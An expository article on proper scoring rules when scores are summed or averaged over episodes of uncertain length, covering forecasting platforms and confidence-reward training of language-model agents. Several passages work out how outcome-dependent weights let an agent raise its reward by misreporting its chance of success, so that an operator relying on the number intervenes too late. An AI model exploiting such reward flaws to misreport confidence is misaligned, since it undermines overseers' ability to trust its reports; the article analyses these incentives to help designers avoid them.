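# Honest Probability Reports When Rewards Add Up Over Episodes of Uncertain Length

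## Scoring one probability, and scoring many over time

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the answer is known. Meteorologists developed such formulas to grade weather forecasts. Forecasting websites now use them to rank users, and developers of language models use them as training rewards. The best-known rules are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster cannot raise its expected score by stating a probability other than the one it believes. This theorem applies to one probability that receives one score. In practice, a forecaster often states many probabilities during an episode, which may end early, late or without an answer, and another formula must combine the scores into one reward. Misreporting can then bring a higher expected reward than honesty, even if every score comes from a proper rule.

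### One report and one score

The *outcome*, written Y, equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *belief* p is the probability the forecaster holds, given everything it has seen so far. The *report* q is the probability it states, which may differ from p. For a language model, "belief" need not mean anything psychological. If the event is finishing a task, p can be defined as the probability of eventual success given the history up to that step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses this probability as the target when training agents to state their chance of success.

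A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of report and outcome. It is *strictly proper* if, for every belief p, reporting p has a strictly higher expected score than any other report. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition. If other reports can tie with p but not beat it, the rule is only proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of zero–one loss, which depends only on whether the report was on the right side of 50%, so a forecaster who believes 70% has the same expected loss if they report 99%.

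Sensible-looking rules can fail the test outright. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page of the forecasting website, considers paying forecasters the probability that they gave to whatever happened: someone who said 80% gets 0.8 on a yes and 0.2 on a no. Take the question of whether a fair die will show a six. A forecaster who reports the true 1/6 expects 0.72, and one who reports 5% expects 0.80. (Reporting 0% is better still.)

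The *Brier score* repairs this by squaring the error: (q − Y)². It is a penalty, so lower is better. Its expected value for a forecaster with belief p is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty of the event itself, and the report doesn't affect it. The term (q − p)² is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. With a belief of 50%, reporting 60% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty and reporting 90% adds 0.16. Because a small misreport adds so little, a small distortion elsewhere in the reward can be enough to outweigh the added penalty.

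The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened: ln q after a yes, ln(1 − q) after a no. Here, higher scores are better. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. The logarithmic and Brier scores agree on the best report but differ greatly in how they penalize confident mistakes. By Metaculus' figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the logarithmic score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. When the forecaster is wrong, the same move worsens the Brier score, which never exceeds 1, by about 0.02.

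*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the quadratic rule to Brier in 1950, the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952, and the first clear statement of propriety to McCarthy in 1956. It also warns that authors disagree on whether a higher or lower score is better. As a reward, the Brier score appears as either −(q − Y)² or 1 − (q − Y)². Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the penalty. For a single report, none of these choices changes the best q, because it stays the same when the reward is shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive one. Over an episode, however, the added 1 gives one extra point per step.

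All of this assumes that the forecaster wants to maximize their expected score. Witkowski and colleagues show that this assumption fails in a contest that gives a prize only to the top-ranked forecaster, but that problem is separate from adding up scores over time.

### An agent with at most 50 steps

Suppose an AI agent works on a task with a *planned horizon* of 50 steps, the longest the episode can last. At every step it takes an action and reports the probability that the task will succeed. It starts with a belief of 50%. Successful attempts finish at step 10, just after the tenth report, and failing attempts run on to step 50. The agent sees nothing in the first ten steps that distinguishes the two, but it knows this timetable, so its belief drops to zero if it reaches step 11. An honest agent therefore reports 50% at each of the first ten steps and, in a failing episode, 0% at each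 of the remaining forty.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in practice. Hathidara ran a language-model agent on household tasks in a text-based simulator with a limit of 30 steps. Before any training, 20.1% of its episodes succeeded, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful episodes, so failing attempts lasted about four times as long as successful ones on average. They lasted longer because an agent stops once it has solved its task and otherwise keeps trying until the limit. Failing attempts would be shorter in other tasks, such as those where one fatal mistake ends the attempt at once.

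### Five ways to get one reward

The simplest way to combine the step scores is to add them up until the episode ends. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes forecasting agents trained to maximize such a sum. Each date on which the agent forecasts contributes the negative Brier score plus a small reward for correct formatting.

A designer can instead average the score by dividing the sum by the number of steps taken. Forecasting platforms do this in continuous time with *standing reports*, which keep earning a score until the forecaster replaces them. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) gives the formula for Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, which integrates the Brier score over the time that the forecaster had a prediction standing and divides by the time that the question was open. Some AI benchmarks use similar scores. In *ReLiveGym* (2026),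 agents maintain forecasts on 60 prediction-market questions over 31 days, and each question's score is the time integral of the Brier score divided by the length of the window in which the question was visible. *ReLiveGym* adapts its set-up from *FutureSim* (2026), whose instructions to the agent also mention a time-weighted score.

Metaculus instead divides by the full period for which the question was scheduled to run. If the answer arrives early, the remaining time counts as a score of zero. In the 50-step example, this means dividing by 50 whether the episode lasted ten steps or fifty. For a single task, this only scales down the plain sum. The division matters when a total combines tasks with different horizons.

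Another option is to score one report once and give the reward when the answer arrives. Discounting then makes the reward count for less the longer the wait, either because the forecaster is impatient or because the training algorithm multiplies later rewards by a factor below one. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) analyses this case for human forecasters who receive their reward as soon as the event occurs.

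The last option computes a single number from the complete sequence of reports and outcomes, rather than scoring each step separately. The standard example is *expected calibration error*, as defined in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026). This measure groups the reports by the value stated, so that all the 50% reports go together. In each group, it takes the gap between the stated value and how often the event happened. It then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the reports.

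The table shows what the honest agent in the example would receive under each form. The step reward is 1 − (q − Y)², the single reward depends on the report at step 1, and the discount is 1% per step.

| Form of the reward | Task succeeds (10 steps) | Task fails (50 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum to the end | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| Average over the steps taken | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Sum divided by the planned horizon | 0.15 | 0.95 |
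| One discounted payment at the end | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| One minus expected calibration error | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The rows for the plain sum and expected calibration error depend heavily on details. If the step reward were −(q − Y)², the plain sum would be −2.5 in both columns, because the forty correct reports of 0% would earn nothing instead of forty points. Expected calibration error changes with the amount of data. If one successful and one failing episode are pooled, the agent has reported 50% twenty times and succeeded in exactly half of those cases, so the error is zero.

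To tell whether an honest report gives the agent the highest expected total, we have to compare it with what the agent would have expected from a different report at the same moment. The size of the total alone doesn't show this. The result depends on whether the report's *weight*, the factor that multiplies its score in the total, is related to the outcome.

### What brings the episode to an end

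In the example, the *ending time* is either 10 or 50, and the agent cannot know which in advance. The source of that uncertainty matters.

Events outside the forecaster's control often determine when a question closes. Hoga and Lehmann separate events with a scheduled date, such as next quarter's GDP figure, from events that can happen at any moment, such as a volcanic eruption or the start of a war. A question about an eruption closes when the volcano erupts or the question's time runs out. Some questions don't resolve in time. In *ReLiveGym*, 35 of the 60 questions resolved within the 31 days. In the 50-step example, the agent doesn't control when the episode ends if its course of action is already settled and only luck determines whether step 10 brings success.

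An agent may also control the length of an episode, for example by submitting an answer at step 4 or by putting off finishing a task that it could complete now. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train language models to write long answers with a confidence value after each sentence. The confidence part of the reward is a logarithmic score averaged over the sentences, and the model determines how many sentences there are. A reward of this kind affects what the model does as well as what it reports. The two effects need separate treatment, because an agent can report honestly on an attempt that it has prolonged to increase its reward.

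The report itself can also end the episode. Hathidara wants a confidence value at every step so that a controller could use it to decide whether to trust the agent's next action, abstain, or hand the task to a human. Suppose the operator of the 50-step agent takes over whenever the report falls below 20%. A report of 15% at step 3 then ends the episode, cancels all later scores, and may make it impossible to know whether the agent would have succeeded. If the agent had taken the same actions but reported 25%, the operator would not have taken over at that step.

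### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, this mainly concerned people who run forecasting tournaments, but it now also affects how developers train language models. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a growing set of methods that reward a model based on its stated confidence, some with logarithmic scores and some with Brier scores. For example, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier term to the usual reward for a correct answer. Most of these methods ask for one confidence value per answer, which is close to the case the classical theorem covers. *AlphaBet* and Hathidara's agents go beyond that case because they involve many reports per episode. Forecasting agents also learn from answers that arrive late. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric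 Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) lists several recent projects that train on realized events, market outcomes or delayed labels.

A person on a forecasting site may never notice that the scoring formula favours a slightly dishonest number. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that flawed scores distort human forecasts anyway, as people unconsciously learn what earns points. Reinforcement learning relies entirely on this kind of learning. The algorithm tries out reports and makes those that earn more reward more likely, whether or not they match the frequency of success. How far a given training run moves in that direction is an empirical question, and noise may well swamp a weak incentive. But if the total reward is highest at a report of 80% when the chance of success is 50%, better optimization brings the agent closer to 80%, and an operator who uses the number to decide when to step in will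 do so too late.

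## Why a report's weight must not depend on the outcome

Take a single report q from somewhere in an episode. The forecaster may not know the report's weight in advance, because the weight can depend on how the episode goes. Write w₁ for the expected weight if the event happens (Y = 1) and w₀ for the expected weight if it doesn't, both given everything the forecaster has seen so far. If S(q, Y) is the score, with higher scores better, the report adds on average

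p·w₁·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·w₀·S(q, 0)

to the total. Now divide the coefficients p·w₁ and (1 − p)·w₀ by their sum. They become two probabilities that add up to one, and the expression becomes a positive constant times the expected score of a different forecaster, whose belief is

q* = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀).

Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster with belief q* does best by reporting q*. The real forecaster faces the same expression, so it also does best by reporting q*, whatever it believes. The derivation holds for any strictly proper rule.

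For example, suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the score counts double if it happens, so that w₁ = 2 and w₀ = 1. The best report is then 1/1.5, or about 67%. Under the Brier score, the expected weighted penalty is 0.375 for the honest report of 50% and 0.333 for the report of 67%.

Expressed as odds, the best report is the forecaster's honest odds multiplied by w₁/w₀. The table gives the best report for three beliefs and three values of w₁/w₀.

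| Belief | w₁/w₀ = 1.1 | w₁/w₀ = 2 | w₁/w₀ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

If a score counts only when the event happens, w₀ is zero and the best report is 100% for any belief above zero. Randomness in the weight does no harm by itself. If an organizer draws lots to decide which tenth of the reports to score, each report has the same expected weight whether or not the event happens, so the best report q* equals the belief p.

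### Three conditions for an episode

Honest reporting is optimal throughout an episode if three conditions hold:

1. Given the history at the time of the report, its expected weight is the same under every outcome.
2. The report has no effect on when the episode ends, on its own or later weights, or on any other reward. (It must not change the outcome either.)
3. The total is linear in the scores, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them, plus terms that don't depend on the reports.

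Under these conditions, the expected total equals a constant plus the report's expected score multiplied by a weight the forecaster cannot influence. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two distortions can happen to cancel each other.

A designer can easily overlook the third condition, for example by paying a fixed bonus whenever the Brier penalty on a report is at most 0.16. A forecaster that believes the probability is 50% and reports it honestly has a penalty of 0.25 whatever the outcome, so it never gets the bonus. If it reports 60%, it gets the bonus half the time. The underlying score is proper, but the bonus isn't linear in it. Prizes for the top-ranked forecaster distort reports for the same reason.

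Even when all three conditions hold, the agent has no strict incentive to be honest in a report that has no chance of being scored, because any report does equally well. If a designer announces that only the reports at steps 10, 20 and 30 will count, the agent can state anything at step 7. Choosing the scored step at random after the episode fixes this, as long as the designer draws from all the planned steps and awards nothing if the episode never reached the chosen one. Drawing only from the steps actually taken would give each report a better chance of counting in a short episode than in a long one, which breaks the first condition if successful episodes are shorter. Platform scores that average over the time a question stayed open have the same flaw.

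### Why a plain sum passes

Let T be the step at which the episode ends, and N the planned horizon. If each report made along the way earns its own score, the total is

1[T ≥ 1]·S(q₁, Y) + 1[T ≥ 2]·S(q₂, Y) + … + 1[T ≥ N]·S(q_N, Y),

where 1[T ≥ t] equals 1 if the episode reaches step t and 0 otherwise. These factors look like outcome-dependent weights. In the example of the 50-step agent, failing attempts reach step 30 and successful ones never do.

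But the agent reports at step t only if it reaches step t, and the factor is then 1 whatever the task's outcome, so w₁ = w₀ = 1. The best report is therefore the agent's belief given the history, which includes the fact that the episode is still running. Before the episode starts, the expected total is the sum over all steps of the probability of reaching the step times the average expected score of the reports made there. Since the reports don't affect which steps the agent reaches, it can maximize each term separately, and honest reporting maximizes every term.

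This proof doesn't require the ending time to be independent of the outcome. In the 50-step example, the outcome completely determines the ending time, and the agent still does best by reporting honestly.

The proof requires a fresh report at every step. Suppose the agent states one probability at step 1, cannot revise it, and receives the score again at every step until the episode ends. The report is then scored ten times after a success and fifty times after a failure, so the best report is 5/(5 + 25), or about 17%. If the agent can revise the report at step 11, when it learns that it has failed, the first report is scored ten times in either case and 50% is optimal again. With a plain sum, an honest standing report is therefore optimal if the forecaster can replace it as soon as it learns anything new, including that nothing has happened yet.

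A small bug can also invalidate the proof. If the code ends the episode before it records the score for the last step, the report at step 10 counts only when the attempt fails, so the best report at that step is 0%. The first nine reports are unaffected.

### The same result in statistics

Hoga and Lehmann take the result about unequal weights from Lemma 4 of a 1982 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Lindley was working on a more general question: what numbers would a sensible person state if someone scored them by a rule that need not be proper? Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, sets out the argument. The penalties add up across statements and change smoothly with the number stated. A sensible person avoids any set of numbers if another set would never do worse and would sometimes do better. Lindley proved that such a person's numbers need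 not be probabilities, but that a fixed transformation turns them into probabilities:

P(x) = f′(x, 0) / (f′(x, 0) − f′(x, 1)).

Here f(x, Y) is the penalty for stating x, and f′ is its slope in x. Among the rules Lindley considered, the proper ones are those for which the transformation leaves x unchanged.

For a Brier penalty with weights w₁ and w₀, the transformation is w₀x / (w₀x + w₁(1 − x)). Setting this equal to p and solving for x gives the best-report formula. Someone who knows both weights can also use the transformation to undo the distortion. For example, if w₁ = 2 and w₀ = 1, a report of 67% corresponds to a belief of 50%.

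Economic forecasts often concern a quantity, such as inflation, rather than a yes or no. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the value y that occurs, the best forecast is a density proportional to w(y)·g(y) instead of the believed density g(y). This is the two-outcome formula applied to many outcomes.

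Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, apply this idea to how the public judges experts. Newspapers rarely check forecasts until a crash or an earthquake has occurred, and then they praise whoever predicted it. An evaluator who looks only at those cases gives forecasts zero weight when anything else happens, so a forecaster can do well by always predicting disaster.

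Their simulation shows how badly this can mislead. They drew 10,000 values, each the sum of a predictable part and noise, with the noise making up two thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast exactly that. The "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5, or two and a half standard deviations of the quantity. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. When they kept only values above 1.64, roughly the top 5%, the perfect forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61. The ranking also reversed when they scored full probability distributions with the logarithmic score. When the quantity was predictable enough, though, the perfect forecaster did better even among the extreme cases.

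Sorting forecasts by outcome can mislead even when none are discarded, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out. If a forecaster honestly reports 50% for a thousand events and half of them occur, its reports look too low for the 500 that occurred and too high for the rest. Similarly, an evaluator who averages an agent's confidence over failed tasks should expect it to look too high even if the agent is perfectly calibrated. Lerch and colleagues note that sorting by the *forecast* is harmless, since about half of all events given 50% should occur.

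Gneiting and Ranjan propose a sound way to emphasize extreme values. Their score treats a forecast of a quantity as a large set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each threshold z, of whether the value will be at most z. Each gets a Brier score, and the designer chooses in advance how much each threshold counts, so the weight doesn't depend on the outcome. With all the weight on thresholds of 1.64 and above, the perfect forecaster in the simulation had a penalty of 0.018 and the extremist had one of 0.575. The forecaster who ignored the predictable part was close behind the perfect one, at 0.019. So a proper score isn't necessarily good at telling forecasters apart. In another of the simulations, the plain logarithmic score identified the better forecast far more often than the weighted scores did when the threshold was far out in the tail.

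The same distinction applies to agents. An operator who cares most about expensive tasks can weight each report by the task's cost, if that cost is known beforehand. Weighting reports by the damage that occurred would give failures more weight and push the agent's reported chance of success below what it believes.

Sometimes a designer wants to penalize errors more under one outcome, for instance because a false promise of success is worse than needless pessimism. Proper rules can do this without outcome-dependent weights. One family uses a positive function v(t) on the thresholds t between 0 and 1. The penalty for a report q is the integral of (1 − t)·v(t) from q to 1 if the event happens, and the integral of t·v(t) from 0 to q if it doesn't. If p is the believed probability, the slope of the expected penalty is v(q)·(q − p), so reporting q = p minimizes it. With v(t) = (1 − t)², the penalty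 for a report of 50% is about 0.016 after a success and 0.057 after a failure.

### When importance depends on something else

Philosophers reached the same formula while working on a different problem. Epistemic utility theory tries to justify rules of rational belief by treating accuracy as what makes beliefs valuable. It measures accuracy with scores, and its arguments need those scores to be proper. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, observes that some beliefs matter more than others, and that their importance can depend on how the world turns out. For example, details of Lyndon Johnson's early life are worth knowing because he became president, but they would hardly matter if he had lost his second Senate race.

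Levinstein distinguishes importance that depends on whether the proposition is true from importance that depends on some other fact. He accepts that the theory can handle at least some cases of the first kind, and cites the family of rules with v(t). His objection concerns the second kind. His proof shifts a little probability between two possible worlds in which the proposition has the same truth value but different importance. This changes the best number to state without changing the proposition's probability, so no rule of this form can be proper.

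When episode length is uncertain, an agent's best report can change with how quickly it expects to succeed, even if its belief in success stays the same. Suppose that belief is 50%, and the report has weight 3 after a fast success and 1 after a slow success or a failure. If fast and slow successes are equally likely, the average weight after a success, w₁, is 2 and the best report is 67%. If four out of five successes are fast, w₁ is 2.6 and the best report is 72%. If only one in five is fast, the best report is 58%. Someone who receives the report can't convert it back to 50% without also knowing how likely the agent thought a success was to be fast.

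Janda's reply to Levinstein, *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance* (2023), constructs a weighted rule that is strictly proper after all. The rule converts the stated number into another one, then applies the weighted score to the result. Janda illustrates this with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes someone once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the person woken a second time doesn't remember the first. If every waking adds a Brier penalty, heads has weight 1 and tails has weight 2, so the best number to state for heads is 1/3. Janda's rule converts a stated 1/2 into 1/3 before scoring it, which makes 1/2 the best number to state.

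Levinstein's theorem still holds, because it concerns weights applied to a proper rule, and Janda starts from an improper one. But Janda's conversion takes the true belief as an input. He calls this "a demanding assumption" and knows no way to avoid it. It may be tolerable in philosophy, where the theorist can stipulate what the agent believes, but a designer asks for a report because they don't already know the belief.

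The problem is easier when the weights depend only on Y and the designer knows both weights, w₁ and w₀. The designer can then replace every report q by q·w₁ / (q·w₁ + (1 − q)·w₀) before scoring it. The agent does best when the converted number is q*, and an honest report converts to q*. No fixed conversion works in the example with fast and slow successes, because the right conversion depends on the agent's beliefs about speed.

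### Asking how beliefs will change

Even an honest series of reports leaves out how much the forecaster expects to learn later. Chambers and Lambert (2021), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, ask how to pay someone so that they reveal this too. An earlier version, *Dynamically Eliciting Unobservable Information* (Chambers and Lambert, 2014), explains the problem with a ski trip. Alice can book a hotel for $200 on Sunday or for $250 later in the week, and a day of skiing is worth $500 to her if there is snow and nothing otherwise. Bob, a weather expert, puts the chance of snow at 50%. If he expects no further news, she should book now, for an expected gain of $50. If he expects to revise his forecast on Wednesday to either 20% or 80%, with equal probability, she should wait and book only if it rises to 80%, for an expected gain of $75. Bob's report of 50% is honest in both cases, so Alice can't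 decide from it alone whether to wait.

They solve this by letting Bob choose between options whose value depends on how much he expects to learn. For example, Bob might be offered the right to sell on Wednesday, for $0.50, a ticket that obliges the seller to pay $1 if it snows. If he expects no news, this right is worth nothing to him. If he expects to move to 20% or 80%, he will sell at 20% for an expected profit of $0.30 and do nothing at 80%, so on Sunday the right is worth $0.15. His choice between this right and a sure $0.10 therefore reveals which he expects. To distinguish all possible expectations, Alice draws the selling price and the sure payment at random and makes the best choices for Bob based on his reports. Averaging over her draws gives a single payment formula, under which Bob does best only by reporting truthfully on both days. With more dates, Bob first picks a menu of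 menus, then a menu from it, and so on.

Chambers and Lambert prove that using one scoring rule for Bob's forecast of his own revision and another for the revised probability, though simpler, cannot ensure honest reports. Bob's second report is also the outcome used to score his first, which violates the condition that a report must not affect other rewards. Making the second rule stricter doesn't solve this in general. If a misreport of size d gains about c·d under the first rule and loses K·d² under the second, the best misreport is c/(2K), which shrinks as K grows but never reaches zero.

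The 2014 version assumes that Bob maximizes his expected payment and receives it when the outcome becomes public, on a date known in advance. His patience then doesn't matter, because waiting reduces the value of every possible payment by the same factor. Chambers and Lambert later extended the method to possibly infinitely many periods, using menus with random deadlines, in the *Supplement to "Dynamic Belief Elicitation"* (2021). But they acknowledge, in a remark that Hoga and Lehmann quote, that time preferences "complicate the task of elicitation". If the payment arrives whenever the event happens, it comes sooner under some outcomes than under others. A forecaster who discounts the future then gives more weight to the outcomes that pay sooner, even if the scoring formula treats all outcomes alike.

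## Averaging a score over the time a question stayed open

Good Judgment Open averages a forecaster's Brier penalties over the days that a question was open. This makes a report's weight depend on the outcome. Suppose a question is scheduled to run for 100 days but resolves on day 10. Each of those ten days makes up a tenth of the average, whereas it would have made up a hundredth if the question had run its full course. On many questions, only one answer can be confirmed early. A prime minister may resign tomorrow, but nobody can know that they stayed in office all year until the year is over. An early report on whether they will resign therefore counts for more if the answer is yes.

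### A 10% chance that pays best at 74%

Sempere and Lawsen prove the flaw with a question that has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. The forecaster reports q for the first two weeks. If nothing has happened by then, it switches to 0%, which is correct and costs nothing. After a "yes", q was the only report, so the average penalty is (1 − q)². After a "no", q stood for two weeks out of 52, so the average is (2/52)·q². The expected penalty is

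0.1·(1 − q)² + 0.9·(2/52)·q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%. The best-report formula gives the same answer, since the early report weighs 26 times as much after a "yes". An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.081, and one who reports 74% expects 0.026.

In a milder example, a "yes" has a 60% chance and can only arrive halfway through the planned period. The best report for the first half is 75%, with an expected penalty of 0.150, compared with 0.168 for the honest report of 60%. Under an ordinary Brier score, the honest report would have the lower expected penalty, 0.240 compared with 0.2625.

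Sempere and Lawsen call the distortion "practically unbounded", because the best report approaches 100% as the early period becomes a smaller share of the whole. Their numerical example is wrong. They consider an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and give 99.86% as the best report, which would be correct for someone who believed 50%. They use 1 in place of the belief, 0.01. The correct figure is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/730), or about 88%, which is still a severe distortion of a 1% belief.

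As evidence that real forecasts show this pattern, they cite a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister before 23 April 2021. They consider the crowd's early probabilities too high. He had been in office for 2,346 days when the question opened, so Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates an event's risk from how long it has gone without happening, gives him about a 7% chance of leaving within the question's 182 days. But one question is weak evidence, and forecasters may have had good reasons to expect him to leave.

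### Does the flaw reward extreme forecasts?

The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, combined many people's probabilities and then *extremized* the result, pushing it towards 0% or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen ask whether a flawed score made this look better than it was. In their example, an event has a 25% chance of happening on each of four days, unless it has happened already. The honest reports on successive days are 68%, 58%, 44% and 25%, and the extremized ones are 75%, 65%, 35% and 20%.

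Extremizing lowers the expected penalty from 0.193 to 0.185 if the score is an average over the days the question was open. If the divisor is always four days, extremizing raises the penalty from 0.154 to 0.158. (Sempere and Lawsen print 0.182 and 0.160 for the extremized reports, but their own formula gives these slightly different values.)

All of the gain comes from the first two days. The best reports under the flawed average are 84%, 68%, 48% and 25%, none of them below the honest number, so pushing the later reports down made the score worse. The flaw rewards shifting reports towards whichever answer can end the question early. This is the same as extremizing only when that answer is already more likely. If the question had been whether the event would *fail* to happen, the best reports would have been too low.

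Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the published findings about extremizing was small. They also doubt that this effect decided the tournament. Good Judgment's reported lead over the other research teams was 35% to 72%, while the distortions in Sempere and Lawsen's examples were perhaps 10% to 20%.

### Agents and repeated risks

The same arithmetic applies to the agent with at most 50 steps, which is equally likely to succeed at step 10 or fail at step 50. If its reward is the average score over the steps taken, each of its first ten reports has weight 1/10 after a success and 1/50 after a failure. The best value for each of these reports is therefore 5/(5 + 1), or 83%, although the agent believes 50%. Its expected average penalty is 0.15 if it reports honestly and 0.083 if it reports 83% in those ten steps.

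If failures came at step 10 and successes at step 50, the best report would be 17%, so a designer can't correct for the averaging by assuming agents will always sound too confident. The *ReLiveGym* benchmark divides each question's score by the time the question was visible, which creates the same incentive if questions disappear when they resolve. Training code that divides by the length of a response can create a similar incentive.

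The flaw also appears when the risk is the same at every step. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of breaking at each step, and the episode ends only when it breaks, so an episode lasts ten steps on average. Before each step, the agent reports the probability that the machine will break during that step.

First, suppose the agent must give the same report q every time. Under a plain sum, it expects nine penalties of q² and one of (1 − q)². The total, 9q² + (1 − q)², is lowest at the honest report of 10%. Under an average, an episode of T steps has the penalty

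((T − 1)·q² + (1 − q)²) / T.

The expected value of this is lowest when q equals the expected value of 1/T, which is (0.1/0.9)·ln 10, or about 26%.

The gap arises because 1/T is the share of an episode's steps at which the machine breaks. In one episode out of ten, the machine breaks on the first step, so that share is 100%. An average over episodes gives such an episode the same weight as one that lasted thirty steps. Weighting every step equally gives a frequency of 10%.

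If the agent can vary its reports, the best first report is 0.1/0.256, or about 39%. If the machine breaks at step 1, the score depends on this report alone. The best reports then fall to 29% at step 2, 24% at step 3, 20% at step 5 and 16% at step 10, and keep falling towards 10%. An operator who trusted these reports would conclude that the machine becomes safer the longer it runs, when the risk never changes.

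### Dividing by the planned horizon

The repair is to divide by the time that the question was scheduled to run, even if it ends early. In the two-week example, the report q then has weight 2/52 after a "yes" as well as after a "no". The expected penalty on it becomes

(2/52)·(0.1·(1 − q)² + 0.9·q²),

and the common factor has no effect on the best report, which is 10% again.

In general, the repaired total is the plain sum divided by a constant, so honest reporting is optimal whenever it is optimal under the plain sum. Sempere and Lawsen sketch a proof for continuous time. They cut the planned period into short intervals, treat each as a separate question with its own Brier score and a weight proportional to its length, and let the intervals shrink until the sum becomes an integral.

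Metaculus explains its scoring the same way, using the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. The question can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only in 2030, so without the repair a forecaster could gain by reporting almost 100% at first and lowering the number later. Metaculus notes that the days need not have equal weights, as long as the weights are fixed in advance.

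The drawback is that forecasters earn less when a question resolves early. A forecaster who is confidently right about a 100-day question that resolves on day 10 gets only a tenth of the score. This surprised new Metaculus users often enough that the site added a help entry titled "Why did I get a small score when I was right?" The terminology is also confusing, because Metaculus calls the repair "score truncation" while Sempere and Lawsen describe it as *not* truncating the participation rate.

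The size of the loss depends on what a score of zero means. On Metaculus' Baseline score, which is a rescaled logarithmic score, a report of 50% earns zero. An early resolution therefore pulls scores towards zero, which lowers a good forecaster's score and raises a bad forecaster's. For a Brier penalty, zero is perfect, so the days after an early resolution count as perfect forecasts. None of this changes the best report, but it matters to a forecaster choosing which questions to answer, or to an agent that can choose when to finish.

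The organizers of the IARPA tournament divided each question's total score by the number of days the question was actually open. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that some questions were open for a week and others for many months, so the long questions would have dominated a pool of all the daily scores. Averaging within each question first and then across questions made every question count equally. But a question about military conflict between China and North Korea in 2014 would have closed on the day a conflict began, or at the end of the year if there was none, so the weight of each day's score depended on the outcome.

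Pooling would have almost eliminated the incentive. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) analyses 498 questions from the tournament, which were open for 112 days on average, or roughly 56,000 question-days in total. With a divisor that large, it hardly matters whether one question lasts two weeks or a year, and the best report in the 10% example would be 10.06%. Dividing by the planned length removes the incentive completely and still gives every question the same total weight in advance.

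### Forecasters who don't update

Like the plain sum, the repair assumes that forecasters keep their reports current. Suppose someone enters a single number in the two-week example and never returns. The site keeps scoring this standing report for two weeks if the answer is "yes" and for 52 weeks if it is "no". After division by the planned year, the best number is

0.1·2 / (0.1·2 + 0.9·52),

or about 0.4%.

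Under the flawed average, the same person would do best by honestly reporting 10%, because the average of an unchanging penalty is that penalty, no matter how long the question was open. Each formula is therefore right for only one of the two kinds of forecaster. The table shows the best initial report for a forecaster who believes the probability is 10%, and who will next look at the question after a given time and change the report to 0% if the event hasn't happened.

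| Next look at the question | Average over the time open | Division by the planned year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 2 weeks | 74% | 10% |
| After 4 weeks | 59% | 5.3% |
| After 13 weeks | 31% | 1.7% |
| After 26 weeks | 18% | 0.8% |
| Never | 10% | 0.4% |

Neither formula makes honesty optimal for a forecaster who updates only every few weeks. Human forecasters often do this because it is tedious to revise dozens of forecasts every day just to account for the passage of time, but the designer of an AI agent can require a new report at every step.

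Another option is to score only the report standing at one fixed moment. Metaculus offers this as a "spot score", usually taken when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. If the moment comes before the question can resolve, the report counts once under either outcome, so even a forecaster who never returns should report 10%. If the moment comes in week 10 of the example, a report that the forecaster makes in week 1 and never updates counts only if the event has not happened by then, so the best number to report is 0%.

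### How the platforms changed their rules

Metaculus originally scored only the last forecast before a question closed. In October 2016, it began averaging scores over time to reward early forecasts and to fix "a concern with how early resolutions are treated", as its *New scoring system* explains.

Last-minute forecasts then had almost no effect on the score. Metaculus disliked this because it thought the crowd's closing forecast was probably the most useful thing the site produced. Eight days later, it changed the formula to give about two thirds of the weight to the time average and one third to the final forecast, according to Metaculus' *Importance of final predictions restored*.

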